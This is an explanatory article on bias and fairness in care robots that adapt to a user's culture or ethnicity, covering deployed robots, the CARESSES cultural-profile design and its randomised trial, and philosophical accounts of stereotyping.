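# Bias and fairness in socially assistive robots that adapt to a user's cultural or ethnic background

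## Care robots and the ways they adapt to a user

Socially assistive robots help people through social interaction (talk, gesture, encouragement) rather than physical work. Many keep older people company or remind them to take medicine, eat, drink and exercise, and in those settings they are called "care robots" for short. Some care robots adapt their greetings, topics or advice to the user's culture or ethnic background. This may make the care fit the user better, but it may also impose assumptions about a group on an individual. Separately, a robot may work less well for some groups than for others. Research on bias and fairness in care robots deals with both problems.

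The roboticists David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić introduced the term in a 2005 conference paper, *Socially Assistive Robotics*. According to *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025), a short review from the University of Illinois, the pair wanted robots to build close and effective interactions with a user and to produce measurable progress in convalescence, rehabilitation or learning. In their account, such a robot was social because it could speak, gesture and take input directly from the user. The Illinois reviewers find this account incomplete because it leaves out whether the robot follows sociocultural norms or is aware of the social situation around it.

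That omission would matter less for a robot that lifts and carries, because it can still do its job if it addresses users rudely. But when a robot helps by talking, it fails at its job if it addresses users in a way that offends them or picks a topic that bores them.

### What care robots do in 2026

Navel, a robot about 72 centimetres tall with large, expressive eyes, works in German care homes. It calls residents by name, remembers parts of earlier conversations, tells jokes and recites poems. The International Federation of Robotics case study *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026) describes a pilot that a large non-profit care provider has run in two homes since late 2023. Staff brought the robot out at least two or three times a week, mostly to one resident at a time, for ten to thirty minutes, and stayed to help the conversation along. Many residents enjoyed the visits, though this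 finding rests on observation and staff reports, and the provider's own institute accompanied the project. The robot did not measurably reduce workload and often took up extra staff time. Staff wanted faster responses, steadier speech recognition and more languages. The maker nevertheless said in early 2026 that 100 Navels were in daily use in care homes, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*.

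ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop device, is in thousands of private homes in the United States. It starts conversations without a command, gives reminders about medication and appointments, and gathers information about its owner over time. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, reports that 95 per cent of programme participants felt less lonely. The Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) repeats this figure without giving a comparison group. The center, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch, was still recruiting people aged 65 and over in October 2026 for an eight-week study of how they use ElliQ at home.

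Hyodol is a soft doll used in South Korea that acts like a small grandchild. It sings, reminds users about meals and medicine, and asks them to hold its hand. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use, some in nursing homes and some on loan from local governments, as AFP reported in Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026).

In New Hampshire, a university laboratory is testing a simpler, wheeled robot in the apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, "yes or no". If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) adds that it prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. Because the robot needs only a yes or no, it has less speech to mishear than Navel does, but also far fewer chances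 to respond tactfully or tactlessly.

Care robots can do little reliably beyond this kind of prompting. In Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), Cardiff University researchers Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis judge that the technology is best at monitoring and prompting. The companion systems now on trial in Britain cannot wash or dress people, or help them up after a fall.

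### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

The same model of robot can behave differently with two people for different reasons. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of these reasons by who starts the change, how it happens and how long it lasts.

Customisation means that the user changes the robot's settings herself. She might pick a voice or decide how often the robot may interrupt her, and the setting stays until she changes it again. She can see what changed and why. Customisation takes effort, and people without the time, technical skill or confidence to adjust settings benefit least, which probably includes many care home residents.

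A care robot can adapt without any memory of the user, for example by lowering its voice in a quiet room or turning to face whoever is speaking. This behaviour may come from hand-written rules or from a model trained on data about many people. Either way, the robot responds to the circumstances or to the type of person it classifies the user as, and its design often relies on assumptions about an average user.

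Personalisation is also initiated by the robot, but it is based on what the robot has learned about one individual. For example, a robot might move a resident's morning reminder from eight o'clock to half past nine because that resident sleeps late.

Andriella and colleagues treat these as regions on a continuum, and real robots combine them. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. For example, *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* counts a user's choice of voice, colour or language as personalisation, but Andriella and colleagues would call this customisation.

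This distinction matters because adjusting to someone's background is adaptation, though it usually looks like personalisation. Suppose a robot bows to a resident because her file lists her as Japanese. She is the only resident it bows to, but it is responding only to the label and would bow to anyone else who had it. The Hyodol doll does not even need a label. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, gave it a dependent character because many older Koreans spent their lives in gruelling work for their families and feel empty once nobody needs them. Kim wrote the doll's scripts from real interviews. The result evidently suits Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who told AFP she prefers the doll to people, but another woman her age may be tired of being needed.

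### The user model and the cold start

To personalise its behaviour, a robot stores what it has learned about a person in a user model, its estimate of their preferences, abilities and habits. Andriella and colleagues list four kinds of input to this model: traits that change slowly or not at all, including primary language and cultural background; behaviour, from a passing smile to a daily routine; performance on a particular task; and direct instructions from the user. A robot can also track its confidence in the model and ask the user a question when their recent behaviour contradicts the model.

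Treating cultural background as something that barely changes is convenient for software, but it probably doesn't describe people accurately. For example, Mrs Mehta, an invented resident aged 82, was born in Gujarat, in western India, and has lived in Leicester for fifty years. She speaks English with a Gujarati accent, is no longer religious, and likes brass bands.

When a care robot first meets a new resident, it has her name, her age and perhaps a line or two from a form. During this period, called the cold start, the robot must act although it knows almost nothing about her. Andriella and colleagues warn that the cold start can push a system towards stereotypical assumptions. This happens because the robot lacks information, not because of a programming error. If it has to choose a song, what it knows about people with a similar background may be all it has to go on. Some designers openly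 accept this. The CARESSES project, for example, started its robot with default guesses about the user's culture and let conversation revise them.

How fast the guess gives way to the person depends on a design choice, and a simple formula shows it. Let *g* be the share of people in her group who would say yes to devotional songs. Let *k* be the weight the designer gives to that figure, counted as a number of imaginary earlier answers. After *n* real offers, of which she has accepted *y*, the robot's estimate that she will say yes to the next one is

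(*k* × *g* + *y*) / (*k* + *n*)

With made-up values of *g* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, the estimate starts at 0.8. If Mrs Mehta refuses every time, it falls to 0.5 after six refusals and drops below 0.5 only after the seventh. With one offer per session, at the two or three sessions a week of the German pilot, that means about three weeks of unwanted devotional songs. If the designer had less confidence in the group figure and set *k* to 2, two refusals would be enough to bring the estimate below 0.5.

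The formula also has no data on activities the robot never offers. If the robot suggests only what her group supposedly likes, it collects no evidence about whether she likes brass bands. Asking her directly about music would resolve this on the first day, provided she can answer and the robot understands her answer.

### Five kinds of background

"Background" covers at least five different things, and each is a poor substitute for the others. The table gives one example of each substitution going wrong.

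| Kind | What it means | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | The values, habits and ways of communicating that a person has learned and lives by | As a guide to ethnicity: an Englishwoman who married into a Punjabi family may cook and celebrate as her in-laws do |
| Ethnicity | Membership of a group with a shared descent or history, usually as the person herself reports it | As a guide to nationality: many Gujarati families in Leicester came from Kenya or Uganda, and some of their members have never been Indian citizens |
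| Nationality | Citizenship, a legal status | As a guide to language: a robot that greets every Indian citizen in Hindi will puzzle many Tamil speakers |
| Language | What a person speaks, and what she prefers to speak | As a guide to culture: a Scot and a Jamaican may share English and differ over food, worship and how to address a nurse |
| Perceived race | The category in which other people, or a camera, place someone by appearance | As a guide to ethnicity: "South Asian" takes in a Sri Lankan Buddhist and a Guyanese Christian whose forebears left India in the nineteenth century |

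Researchers also conflate these. Several of the findings on culture that the Illinois reviewers cite compare participants from the United States with participants from Japan or South Korea, so "culture" there means country. In another study they cite, from 2013, Trovato and colleagues found that people liked and accepted a robot more when it greeted them in their own language and in a culturally fitting way, such as a bow for Japanese participants. This supports adapting, but when a greeting combines language and gesture, a designer cannot tell which of the two made the difference. A designer deciding how a robot should greet Mrs Mehta needs to know, because although her first language is Gujarati, she may find it odd to hear it from a machine after fifty years in Leicester.

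### How the robot gets the information

The most direct way for a robot to learn a user's tastes is to ask, but the question has to be the right one. If the robot asks Mrs Mehta where she is from, she may well say Leicester, which may tell the robot little about her tastes. Self-report also suits some residents better than others. In the Navel pilot, most residents needed staff support during their conversations with the robot.

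Staff can enter the information instead, from an admission form or from what the family tells them. Claude Toussaint, the founder of Navel Robotics, told heise online that it should be possible to give the robot more information about its target group and adjust its speech tempo and response delay to match. A longer pause could help people who speak slowly, but the setting is for a group, and someone has to notice when a resident does not belong in it. The information on a form can also be out of date. If a nephew writes "Hindu" on Mrs Mehta's form, the robot will use information that has been wrong for decades.

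The third route is inference, in which software guesses a person's background from her name, accent or face. Apart from whether this is lawful, each clue is weak. The surname Mehta, for example, occurs among Hindus, Jains and Parsis. An accent roughly indicates where someone learned English, but not which language she would prefer to speak. A face shows, at most, what race she appears to be.

Recognising a person's face is a different task from guessing their ethnicity from it. Willi, the robot in DW's *AI in nursing homes* (2026), recognises faces and remembers previous conversations. To do this, its software has to identify the resident but doesn't need to infer her ethnicity.

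Even correct inferences about a user's age, gender and ethnic background do not establish her individual tastes. If the software correctly identifies a user as an 82-year-old woman of Gujarati origin, for example, it still has no way of knowing whether she likes brass band music.

### A wrong guess and a worse service

If a care robot mistakenly plays devotional songs to Mrs Mehta, the error is in its user model of her, and evidence about her can correct it.

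She may also get worse service because the robot works less well for people like her. If its speech recognition makes more errors on Gujarati-accented English, she and other residents with that accent will repeat themselves, wait longer and perhaps give up. This is called a group gap, which is the difference between two groups of users in average service quality, meaning how well the robot understands them, responds suitably and improves their wellbeing. Gaps can also occur between age groups. Galvez Trigo and Willis cite a review of software that reads emotion from faces, which found that such systems performed worst on older faces, with anger and neutral expressions among the least reliably recognised. A robot that relies on such software may misread an old woman's mood even if it applies no stereotype to her and has accurate information about her taste in music.

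Wrong guesses based on ethnicity and poorer performance for an ethnic group can each occur without the other. A robot that recognises every word Mrs Mehta says may still keep offering her devotional songs, and one that has a record of her interest in brass bands may mishear her when she asks for water. Her reaction exposes a wrong guess, often within a single conversation. She cannot detect a performance gap between groups herself, because she cannot tell how well the robot understands other users, so somebody has to compare many users to find it. Deleting ethnicity from the user model would prevent some of the wrong guesses, but it would not improve recognition of her accent, and it would remove a record that helps anyone trying to measure the gap.

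## Cultural competence: starting from a cultural profile

A care robot that knows nothing yet about a new user can start from a cultural profile, a set of default guesses based on the culture the user says she belongs to or the one somebody else assigns her. The best-documented attempt is CARESSES, a project that the European Union and the Japanese government funded for 37 months from January 2017. Its researchers wrote profiles for English, Indian and Japanese care home residents and installed the profiles on Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. They then ran a randomised trial to test whether the residents benefited.

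### The nursing model and the case for it in robots

CARESSES took its central idea, cultural competence, from transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care. Cultural competence is the ability to give care that fits a person's cultural values and ways of communicating. *Papadopoulos, Tilki and Taylor Model for developing cultural competence* (2001) describes how nurses acquire it. They start with cultural awareness, examining their own backgrounds and how these affect what they notice in others. They add cultural knowledge, preferably through contact with people from other groups, and cultural sensitivity, which shows in trust, respect and a willingness to negotiate. They are competent when they can use all of this to assess and treat patients.

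*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the steps with an American health worker whose Tibetan patient sticks out his tongue at her. If she is culturally aware, she realises that her first reaction, that he is being rude, comes from her own upbringing. If she has the relevant knowledge, she recognises the gesture as a formal Tibetan greeting. If she is culturally sensitive, she might then return the gesture and ask him about it.

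The first step, awareness, does not transfer to a robot because, as Bruno and colleagues accept, a robot has no values of its own to examine. In their version, "awareness" means working out what the user's words and gestures mean, and experts decide in advance how the robot should show sensitivity. The self-examination is still necessary, so the designers have to do it.

Alessandro Saffiotti of Örebro University, one of the project's partners, argues in CORDIS's *The world's first culturally sensitive robots for elderly care* that today's robots are not culturally neutral, because they unintentionally reflect the culture of the people who build and program them. A robot that shakes hands and uses first names, for example, already has a cultural profile, even if nobody wrote it down. If he is right, a designer who leaves culture out of the specification makes her own habits the default.

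Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, argue that robot builders had worked on what a robot should do for people and neglected how it should do it, and that a robot that behaves identically with everyone is bound to fail. They cite an experiment in which American and Chinese participants solved a task with advice from a robot and trusted it more when it kept to the norms of their own culture. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) also gave a commercial reason for cultural customisation, which they expected to help companies sell robots across borders.

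The team started from group-level knowledge mainly to save time. A robot that knew only about the individual would need a long, tedious set-up, or would have to work with reduced functions for an unpredictable time while it learned. Relying on group knowledge alone, however, would lead the robot to assume that every British woman has tea at five. Bruno and colleagues therefore wanted it to make "educated guesses" that the user could confirm or reject. They designed a preliminary evaluation, with 159 Italian and German volunteers and 122 habits, attitudes and social norms, to test the claim that such guesses reduce the number of questions needed. The project left it to the trial to test whether older people are better off with such a robot.

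### How a profile turns into behaviour

*Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes how experts in transcultural nursing developed guidelines for such a robot. They began by writing scenarios of daily life with an older person and noting what the robot would need to do in each, and roboticists told them what was feasible. The nursing researchers then drew the guidelines from the scenarios, published research and observation in care homes. The guidelines cover the goals the robot may suggest, its actions (including details such as volume and distance), norms about matters such as privacy, and topics of conversation.

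Each guideline names a situation, a cultural group, what the robot should do or say, and how likely this is to suit a member of the group. One guideline has the robot bring up Hindi films with an Indian user in the afternoon. Another has it ask an English woman whether she belongs to a bridge club, a choir or a book club. When the robot nods, it moves its head up and down for an English user and from side to side for an Indian one.

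The programmers then put the guidelines into a knowledge base built around an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. It has three layers. The first contains concepts that apply whatever the user's culture, such as films, card games and greetings. The second gives these concepts a likelihood for each culture, along with suitable questions and remarks. The third is the user model, which holds what the robot has learned about one particular person.

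The software converts the five grades of likelihood into numbers. "Very high" becomes 0.7, "high" becomes 0.4, and the three lower grades become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Sgorbissa and colleagues explain that precise figures are very hard to get from statistics, so they made rough estimates from the literature and the web. They interpret each number as a conditional probability. The film guideline is graded "high", so taken literally, an Indian user has a 0.4 chance of liking Bollywood films, and a robot that assumed she did would be wrong about six times in ten. The numbers make more sense as a ranking of what the robot should try first.

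In conversation, the robot works through a tree of topics. The user's culture is at the root, and the branches become more specific, for instance from religion to Hinduism, Hindu festivals and Diwali. The robot picks a topic at random, favoring more likely ones, or jumps to one when the user says a keyword such as "movie". It then asks about that topic. A clear yes sets the user's likelihood for the topic to 1, a clear no sets it to 0, and an answer such as "sometimes" puts it in between.

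In the earlier formula for Mrs Mehta and the devotional songs, this amounts to setting *k* to zero, so a single clear answer completely replaces the group figure. She would have to refuse only once, but a single misheard answer would also be treated as certain until something corrected it.

The robot also extends what it learns to related topics using a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about one item changes the estimates for others. Sgorbissa and colleagues give the example of Mrs Chaterjee, an invented Indian user who loves bridge, although card games have a low likelihood in the Indian profile. When the robot learns this, the network raises its estimates for other card games and for English hobbies in general. In a demonstration, an Indian character called Kabir talks about wearing a kimono, and the robot then asks about Japanese breakfasts.

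This saves time if tastes cluster by culture. But it can also move a person from one profile to another. If Mrs Mehta says she likes brass bands, the robot may next offer her a video about the full English breakfast, even though liking brass bands is poor evidence that she likes English food.

### Safeguards against stereotyping

The designers expected to be accused of stereotyping and tried to design against it. Their general procedure is called ADORE, for assess, do, observe, revise and evaluate. The robot repeatedly makes an assumption, acts on it, observes the response and revises the assumption if necessary.

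Several measures support this. The robot chooses topics by weighted chance, so it does not raise the same one with every Indian user. It is supposed to ask before treating any cultural trait as true of the person, and the person's own answers take priority over the profile. Every user also has access to the whole catalogue of concepts. Sgorbissa and colleagues point out that a robot that knew only Bollywood would be of little use to an Indian user who dislikes it and is a fan of Clint Eastwood. According to Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot*, the software can also start a user's profile as a mixture of cultures, since people do not belong to just one.

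These measures work better for topics than for gestures. In the 2018 demonstration, the robot greeted Kabir with a namaste, a slight bow with the palms pressed together, but did not check how he reacted, a step the team had left out for the time being. The robot also tends to state its generalisations aloud. In a sample dialogue by Recchiuto and colleagues, it tells a fictional user, Mrs Smith, that older English people usually prefer to go by their surname, and asks whether it should call her Mrs Smith. She can correct the guess about herself, but asking her does not answer the moral objection that the robot is treating her as a specimen of a group.

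Either the user or the robot can decide which profile applies. In the trial, residents named their own culture. In one of the scripts that guided the design, however, Pepper sees that Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her accordingly. That inference would be wrong for an Englishwoman wearing a sari to a family wedding.

Bruno and colleagues describe a scripted exchange between a robot and Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old who left Cyprus for Britain at 20. The robot asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria", and she is pleased. A real woman might have been less pleased after 55 years in Britain. Scripts like this cannot test a cultural profile, because the same people write the robot's guess and the user's reaction.

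The conference paper *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* makes the more basic objection that the methods robots use to represent knowledge are inadequate for culture, which is dynamic and flexible. CARESSES handles some change, since a user's answers alter its model of her. But they do not alter the entry for "Indian", which stays as the experts wrote it until somebody edits it.

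### The two robots in the trial

To test whether cultural competence helps, the researchers needed a second robot without it. Recchiuto and colleagues explain that this was difficult because a supposedly neutral robot could easily end up with its designers' habits. Ethically, there also had to be genuine uncertainty at the outset about which robot would be better for residents. The researchers settled on a control robot with the same hardware and functions, which chose at random among options from all three cultures.

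| | Culturally competent robot | Control robot |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's culture | The robot has it from the start | The robot does not have it |
| Topics, gestures and suggestions | Better odds for options that suit the culture | Equal odds for every option |
| Remarks | General and culture-specific | General only |
| Depth of conversation | All levels of detail | General level only |
| Learning about the resident | Spreads to related topics | Stays with the topic in question |

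In the sample dialogues, the control robot greets Mrs Smith with "Namaste auntie", comes rather close, speaks rather loudly, and offers her the Japanese film *Rashomon*. Later it asks whether she likes Japanese food. The culturally competent robot waves, keeps its distance and offers *The Ladykillers*, which she loves. With the control robot, she also watches *The Ladykillers*, but only after searching through a list.

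The control robot is therefore a poor stand-in for a robot that makes no cultural assumptions. It makes many, and many of them will be wrong for any one resident. If it chooses among three equally likely greetings, an English resident gets a wave only one time in three. The trial did not include a simpler alternative, such as a robot that says hello and asks the resident what she likes to talk about.

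The two robots also differ in ways that have little to do with fitting a culture. The control robot cannot go into detail on any subject, so residents may find it duller. If the culturally competent robot did better, the reason could be its profile, its richer conversation, the way it spreads what it learns, or the control robot's odd guesses.

### What happened in the care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports results from nine care homes, eight in England and one in Japan. Its first author, Chris Papadopoulos, is a different person from Irena Papadopoulos, of the nursing model. The project was testing its own product, and its partners included Advinia, which owned most of the English homes, and SoftBank Robotics, which makes Pepper.

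Staff nominated 134 residents, of whom 111 passed a screening for memory, frailty and aggression. The researchers excluded another twelve who seemed unlikely to qualify, mostly because of memory problems, which left 99. Of these, 45 consented, 35 started and 33 finished. The most common reason for declining, given by 14 people, was being too tired. The finishers had a mean age of 82, and two thirds were women. Fifteen identified primarily with English culture, fifteen with Indian and three with Japanese.

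That was well short of the 45 people, 15 from each culture, that Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) had planned for in *The CARESSES study protocol*. They had warned that even 45 would be too few for adequate statistical power, which means a real benefit could easily go undetected.

Researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups, balanced by gender. Of the 33 residents who finished, twelve had the culturally competent robot, eleven had the control robot and ten had their usual care with no robot. Those with a robot had it in their bedrooms for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. After a first session of training, they could talk to it, play games, watch videos, listen to music or call their families, while researchers monitored by video from nearby. Residents did not know which version of the robot they had.

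Neither robot learned anything about the individual until the second week, when the researchers switched learning on. For half of the trial, the culturally competent robot therefore used only the profile, without the revision that was supposed to keep the profile from becoming a stereotype.

The table below gives the main results. Each cell shows the mean score before and after the two weeks, except in the last row, where the first score is from the end of week one.

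| Measure | Culturally competent robot (12) | Control robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.00 → 89.33 | 74.18 → 74.91 | 82.80 → 67.60 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on daily activities (0–100, higher is better) | 86.11 → 90.28 | 87.88 → 60.60 | 73.33 → 53.33 |
| Overall mental health (0–100, higher is better) | 77.59 → 78.39 | 73.47 → 67.97 | 76.22 → 63.30 |
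| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence of the robot (0–28) | 20.83 → 22.42 | 19.45 → 21.27 | – |

Papadopoulos and colleagues emphasise their result on emotional wellbeing. After adjusting for starting scores, residents with the culturally competent robot scored significantly better than those with usual care (F = 6.614, p = .019), as did the two robot groups combined (F = 5.128, p = .031). There were no significant effects on physical health or loneliness.

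Most of the first difference comes from the usual-care group, whose mean fell by 15.2 points while the culturally competent robot's group gained 6.3. The spread of scores in the usual-care group also more than doubled, which suggests that a few residents got much worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that some people who had wanted a robot may have been disappointed to see others get one. The robot groups also had something new in their rooms and more contact with researchers, and either could have raised their spirits for two weeks.

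The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested twelve outcomes for this comparison and report no correction for multiple tests. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 46 per cent. The probability is lower here because several of the outcomes overlap, but a single significant result (p = .019) is still weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had tested only that outcome.

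### Comparing one robot with the other

Even a solid advantage over usual care would show only that this robot is better than no robot. Assessing the value of a cultural profile requires comparing the two robots, and the trial provides much less evidence on that comparison.

Residents' ratings of their robot's cultural competence are the most direct measure. At the end of the trial, the culturally competent robot scored 22.42 out of 28 and the control robot 21.27, a difference of 1.15 points. The trial paper reports no significance test for this difference. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the control robot to about 4 points in favour of the culturally competent one. If the true difference were 1.15 points, a trial would need roughly 140 residents with each robot to have an 80 per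 cent chance of detecting it.

The scores after one week are in some ways more informative, because the robots had not yet begun to learn about individuals. The gap was then 1.38 points, also small. Over the second week, the reported totals rose by 1.59 points for the culturally competent robot and by 1.82 for the control, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the culturally competent robot's scores improved more. Summing the four subscales gives a rise of 1.91 for both robots.

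Residents gave surprisingly high ratings to a robot that might greet an English person with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling. Perhaps they were being polite, or interpreted its odd questions as curiosity. Or perhaps a robot's greetings and topics matter less to them than the designers assumed.

The trial paper does not compare the two robots directly on emotional wellbeing. It appears to compare them on overall mental health, but that figure is probably mislabelled. Papadopoulos and colleagues give F = 3.836, p = .065 in their discussion as the difference between the two robots, but their results table lists the same numbers for the culturally competent robot against usual care.

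The effect size in the table, a partial eta squared of .168, helps to decide between the two labels. In this kind of analysis, it equals *F* / (*F* + *d*), where *d* is the number of people in the comparison minus three. With *F* = 3.836, *d* is 19, so the comparison included 22 people. The culturally competent robot and usual care groups had 22 residents in total (12 and 10), whereas the two robot groups had 23. The number of people therefore fits the label in the table rather than the one in the discussion. The discussion's figure for usual care (*F* = 4.249, *p* = .054) does not appear in the results tables.

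The one remaining health measure with a reported test between the robots is how much emotional problems limited people's daily activities. Scores held steady in the culturally competent robot's group and worsened by 27 points in the control group, a difference just short of significance (F = 3.792, p = .066). This is the trial's best evidence for cultural adaptation. But it could equally mean that a robot with badly fitting guesses does harm, which would be a reason to avoid bad guesses but not necessarily to use a profile. On loneliness, the control robot's group improved slightly more.

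The protocol also listed satisfaction with the robot and attitudes to robots as planned measures, but the trial paper reports neither. Satisfaction would have been a more direct sign of a good fit than a general health questionnaire after two weeks.

### Whom the trial tested

The choice of participants made the trial an easy test of the cultural profiles. It recruited people who identified primarily with one of three cultures, so few, if any, would have felt equally English and Indian. Fourteen of the 33 people who finished were Hindu, presumably almost all of them among the 15 Indian residents. The trial therefore barely tested whether an Indian profile that leans towards Hinduism would suit a Muslim, a Sikh or a Christian.

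Residents in England, including the Indian ones, also had to be able to speak English. The robot adapted greetings, topics, manners and films for the Indian residents, but spoke English to them as it did to the others. The trial therefore provides no evidence about older migrants who have little English or have lost it through dementia, and who may have the most to gain from a robot that adapts to them.

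The trial paper also does not break the results down by culture. The twelve people with the culturally competent robot came from all three groups, so such a breakdown would have meant very little. Without one, though, nobody can tell from this trial whether the Indian profile served Indian residents as well as the English profile served English residents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the evidence cautious and ask for larger and longer trials. As of late 2026, no such trial comparing a culturally adapted care robot with an unadapted one appears to have followed. Members of the CARESSES team moved on to what they call "diversity-aware" robots.

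Other researchers still recommend cultural adaptation, but on different grounds. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, published in 2026, concludes from earlier work that care robots should be culturally adaptive rather than culturally neutral. It cites a study of conversational robots for dementia care in India, which found a need for adapted language and more attention to the family's part in decisions, and one from Pakistan, where acceptance depended on the robot speaking Urdu, being sensitive to religion and interacting in a familiar way. Both studies mention language, which the CARESSES trial kept the same for every resident in England.

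## Stereotyping: when a guess from the group fails the person

Stereotyping means applying a picture of a group to one of its members without regard to evidence about that member. A care robot that offers Mrs Mehta devotional songs on its first day because her form lists her as Hindu has guessed wrong if she doesn't want them. It is stereotyping her if it still offers them two months later, after she has turned them down a dozen times. Designers who use cultural profiles defend the first-day guess and expect the robot to drop it long before then. Judging whether they are right takes both ethics and arithmetic.

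### Generalisations, guesses and stereotypes

Suppose that four in ten older Indians in Britain like Bollywood films, roughly the figure used in the CARESSES knowledge base. This is a statistical generalisation that a survey could test, but it doesn't show whether Mrs Mehta, one member of that group, likes them. A robot that suggests a Bollywood film to her on that basis is guessing. If it bases its suggestions on the films she has watched and enjoyed, it is personalising. If it ignores that evidence and keeps suggesting Bollywood films because of her background, it is stereotyping her.

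Philosophers disagree about how widely to use the word "stereotype". Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, reserves it for false or misleading generalisations that people hold rigidly and rarely change when they meet contrary evidence. He imagines a traveller who has heard that people in the American Midwest are unfriendly, but drops the belief at once when he goes there and finds them much like anyone else. The belief had no good basis and did Midwesterners a disservice, but Blum does not count it as a stereotype. Someone who held it as a stereotype would have overlooked the friendly people or treated them as exceptions.

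Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, defines stereotyping much more broadly, as judging someone by a group they belong to or seem to belong to. In one of her examples, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store sees someone in what looks like a staff uniform and expects that person to help. The child is stereotyping, but nobody would blame her. By this definition, every cultural profile consists of stereotypes, but calling them stereotypes is not in itself a criticism.

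Whether truth is a defence against a charge of stereotyping depends on the definition used. Beeghly discusses *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case in which Justice Kennedy argued that mothers plainly have a better chance than fathers of developing a loving relationship with their children, and that a true statement of this kind is not a stereotype. Four justices strongly objected to his analysis. Accurate figures about older Indians do not help Mrs Mehta if the robot ignores her answers, but a designer who reasoned as Kennedy did might conclude that a profile containing such figures cannot stereotype anyone.

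A statement such as "older Indians like Bollywood films" is also hard to judge as true or false, because it doesn't say "most" or "all". Beeghly describes Ariel Cohen's theory that such a sentence can be read in two ways. In the absolute sense, it is true if at least half the group has the trait. In the relative sense, it is true if the trait is more common in the group than among other people. If four in ten older Indians like Bollywood films, the sentence is false in the absolute sense and probably true in the relative one. Blum thinks that people who defend a stereotype as containing a "kernel of truth" often have evidence only that a trait is more common in the group, but use it to support a claim about nearly everyone in it. A robot can use such a comparison to decide what to try first, but not to assume that the user will like it.

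Evidence about a person can also depend on a generalisation about a group. Liu and Liang (2020) consider someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" and concludes that they are a couple. The remark is evidence about those two people, but it supports the conclusion only because couples usually talk that way and other people usually don't. Similarly, if the robot infers from Mrs Mehta's interest in brass bands that she would like a full English breakfast, it uses a fact about her but relies on a generalisation about the English, so this feature can stereotype her even if it is called personalisation.

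### What makes stereotyping wrong

Blum thinks stereotyping is wrong partly because stereotypes are false. A false belief that someone is stingy or stupid, for instance, can be an injustice to her even if it leads to no further harm. But he also describes wrongs that flattering stereotypes share with hostile ones. Both kinds hide what is individual about a person and the variety within a group. Teachers who think of Asian Americans as good students, for example, may fail to notice the ones who are struggling. Similarly, if a care robot's profile included the assumption that Indian families look after their own, the robot might ask Mrs Mehta less often whether she was lonely.

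Beeghly argues that a true generalisation can also wrong someone, so falsity cannot be the core of the problem. She tests the common idea that stereotyping is wrong when it fails to treat a person as an individual, using a protest from 1965. Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, had stopped serving people who looked gay or did not conform to gender norms, on the theory that such customers made trouble. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, replied in a leaflet that each person's behaviour was what mattered. That objection would have applied even if these customers had made more trouble on average.

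Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that we treat someone as an individual if our treatment of her takes account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us. This is more careful than a ban on ever judging people by group membership, which would imply, absurdly, that the lost child did something wrong. It also suits robots well, because an auditor can check whether the robot ignored a record of Mrs Mehta's refusals and whether it could have asked her.

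Beeghly rejects this rule as a complete theory. She imagines a bigot on a passing bus who thinks vile things about the protesters outside Dewey's. He may have led such a sheltered life that no better information is reasonably available to him, but he still wrongs them. The rule also applies to a cup in a cupboard, and nobody wrongs a cup by ignoring information about it, so something else has to explain why people are owed this attention.

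She has a similar answer to the suggestion that stereotyping is wrong only when people refuse to change their minds. The staff at Dewey's might have changed theirs if they had got to know their customers, but they still treated those customers badly that day. Similarly, the fact that a robot can correct an insulting first guess does not excuse the guess.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, explains what is wrong with stereotyping in terms of respect for autonomy. On his account, as Beeghly sets it out, we may still generalise, but we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and must not judge her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to choose. This helps to rank a robot's mistakes. If Mrs Mehta tells the robot that she has given up her religion and it keeps offering devotional songs, it overrides a decision she made about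 her life, which is more serious than the annoyance of a robot that keeps wrongly assuming she takes milk in her tea.

Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood. A robot presumably has no attitudes, so on his view the disrespect would have to lie with people, such as whoever wrote a demeaning profile or saw no need to let residents correct it.

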